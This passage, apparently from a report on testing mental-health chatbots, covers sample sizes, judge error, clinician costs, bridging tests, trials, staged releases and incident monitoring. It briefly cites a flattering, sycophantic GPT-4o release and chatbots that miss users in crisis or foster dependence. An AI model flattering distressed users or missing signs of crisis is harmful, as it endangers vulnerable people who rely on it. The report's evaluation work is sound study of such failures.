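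These studies were not designed to measure rare failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a ten-point scale, which can detect a general decline in quality with fewer conversations than a count of failures can. They also chose difficult users. Difficult cases raise the failure rate, which makes changes much easier to detect, as the last row shows. But a tester who finds that the rate doubled from 20% to 40% on difficult cases still doesn't know what happened to the rate among ordinary users.

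A test that finds no failures can also miss a failure rate high enough to affect many people. If a model has no failures in 3,000 test conversations, its true failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.1% would affect 1,200 of them every week. After 90 test conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3.3%, which would affect about 39,000 people a week.

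#### Why the real number is higher

These calculations assume independent conversations, but repeated conversations with the same profile tend to have similar results. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the correlation between repeats was 0.75. If it were the same for a single chatbot, 90 conversations with 30 profiles would give a tester about as much information as 36 conversations with different profiles. More repeats with the same 30 profiles could not raise that number above 40. To learn about more kinds of user, the tester has to write more profiles. The correlation matters less when comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same profiles, because the differences between profiles largely cancel out.

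Mistakes by the judge increase the number of conversations a test needs. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures but also wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. A rise in the true failure rate from 1% to 2% then looks like a rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, and detecting it takes about 7,900 conversations per version, compared with 2,300 for a judge that makes no mistakes.

Using clinicians instead would be expensive. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid their doctors $65 per session, and a doctor typically rated 16 exchanges in 22 minutes. At those rates, rating every exchange once in 2,300 eight-exchange conversations would take about 420 hours and cost about $75,000. OpenAI could easily afford that for every new model, but most university departments could not. It would be cheaper to have automated judges rate every exchange and clinicians check a random sample, along with all the conversations on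 which the judges disagree.

### Ways to handle a change of version

No method is fast, cheap and able to catch every kind of harm. The table compares six, with rough estimates of speed and cost.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Harms it catches | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Days to weeks | Moderate with automated judges, high with clinicians | Worse handling of any situation in the test | Slow harm, and situations nobody thought to include |
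| Bridging test | Hours to days | Low | The return of known failures | New kinds of failure |
| Trial with a fixed or recorded version | Months to years | Very high | Effects on patients' symptoms and daily life | Rare harm, and harm from later versions |
| Staged release | Days to weeks | Low for a large developer | Sudden changes in anything the developer measures | Anything it doesn't measure, and slow harm |
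| Incident reporting | Weeks to months | Fairly low | Severe or unexpected harm | Cases nobody links to a chatbot |
| Monitoring in use | Continuous | Moderate, or high with follow-up of users | Gradual changes across many users | Harm outside the chat, unless someone follows up |

#### Retests and bridging tests

A full retest makes sense when a developer replaces the language model, since almost any behaviour may have changed. The tester should keep some test situations secret and regularly replace others, so that a developer can't train its model to pass them.

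Repeating every test after each small change would be wasteful. Testers can instead run a bridging test, a short comparison that helps them decide whether evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. The developer and the tester agree in advance which changes require a bridging test, such as a new system prompt, a different crisis filter, or a router that sends distressed users to another model. Outside testers may not hear about such changes, so they should also run the test on fixed dates.

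Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment with replacement replies suggests an efficient way to test a new version of a chatbot. A tester could save each conversation up to the message that the old version handled badly, then have the new version answer that message. The experiment's data contained 518 conversations with a suitable point for this. The tester wouldn't need to simulate the earlier exchanges again, so the test could run in hours.

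However, a test made only of old failures will miss new ones. GPT-5-mini would have easily passed a bridging test built from GPT-4o's worst responses in Keeman and Keeman's study, and testers would not have noticed that its advice about panic attacks was worse. Testers should therefore add a random selection of conversations that went well, and run a full retest if the new version does clearly worse on either set.

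#### Trials with patients

Only a trial can show whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse off than they would have been without it, and such trials are rare. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found no registered randomised trials among them.

The 2025 trial of Therabot, which found large benefits, is the best-known exception. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults either to use the chatbot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Most developers keep a model for longer than four weeks, so researchers could use one version throughout the treatment period. Most of the delay comes from recruitment, analysis and publication, so that version may no longer be the newest when the results appear.

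About half of the participants used the chatbot, enough to detect a large benefit but not a rare harm. The result also applies to Therabot as it was then, with staff monitoring the conversations. A developer who replaced its language model would need some evidence that people still benefited.

If a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a chatbot during a trial, the researchers have to correct it, even though this changes the version being tested. They should then record which participants used which version and when, and compare each group with control participants from the same weeks. Longer trials could plan for such changes by continuing to randomise people after each one.

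#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. Large companies can do this quickly. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 1% is 8 million people, of whom about 12,000 a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could collect 2,300 relevant conversations in less than two days. A 1% release of a mental health app with 50,000 users would reach 500 people, and at the same rate, perhaps one of them would show such signs in a week.

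A fast test is useful only if the developer measures the relevant risk and waits for the results. When OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on live users, it measured whether they liked it. A better plan would have been to set limits in advance on sycophancy and on how often the model failed to notice that a user was in crisis, and to stop the release if the new version exceeded them.

Dependence won't appear in two days. To detect it, a developer could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and compare their sleep, work and social lives with those of users on the new version. This raises an ethical problem if the new version is safer, because the group on the old version would go without the improvement. The developer should end the comparison early if the difference becomes clear.

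#### Incident reports and monitoring

Reports from clinicians and families can reveal harms that testers did not anticipate. Doctors recognised chatbot-related delusions by seeing patients who had them, rather than from benchmark results. But a report is much less useful if it doesn't give the product's name, the dates of use and preferably the conversation.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes a system for collecting these details. Clinicians would send a short report whenever they suspected a chatbot had contributed to an illness. Patients could agree to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and episodes of self-harm. They would store names separately and work in a secure environment. Such a system could reveal a cluster of cases within weeks of a new release, whereas published case reports can take more than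 a year.

As with the published cases, more reports after an update wouldn't prove that the new version was worse. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each version, and usually only the developer can provide those numbers.

Developers can monitor use continuously by scoring a random sample of conversations each week with the same rules. This would show a slow decline that no single update caused. They could also send some users a short questionnaire a week later about their sleep, mood and time spent with other people. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and someone in a severe crisis is unlikely to reply. Hospital records could fill part of that gap if staff had asked about chatbots.
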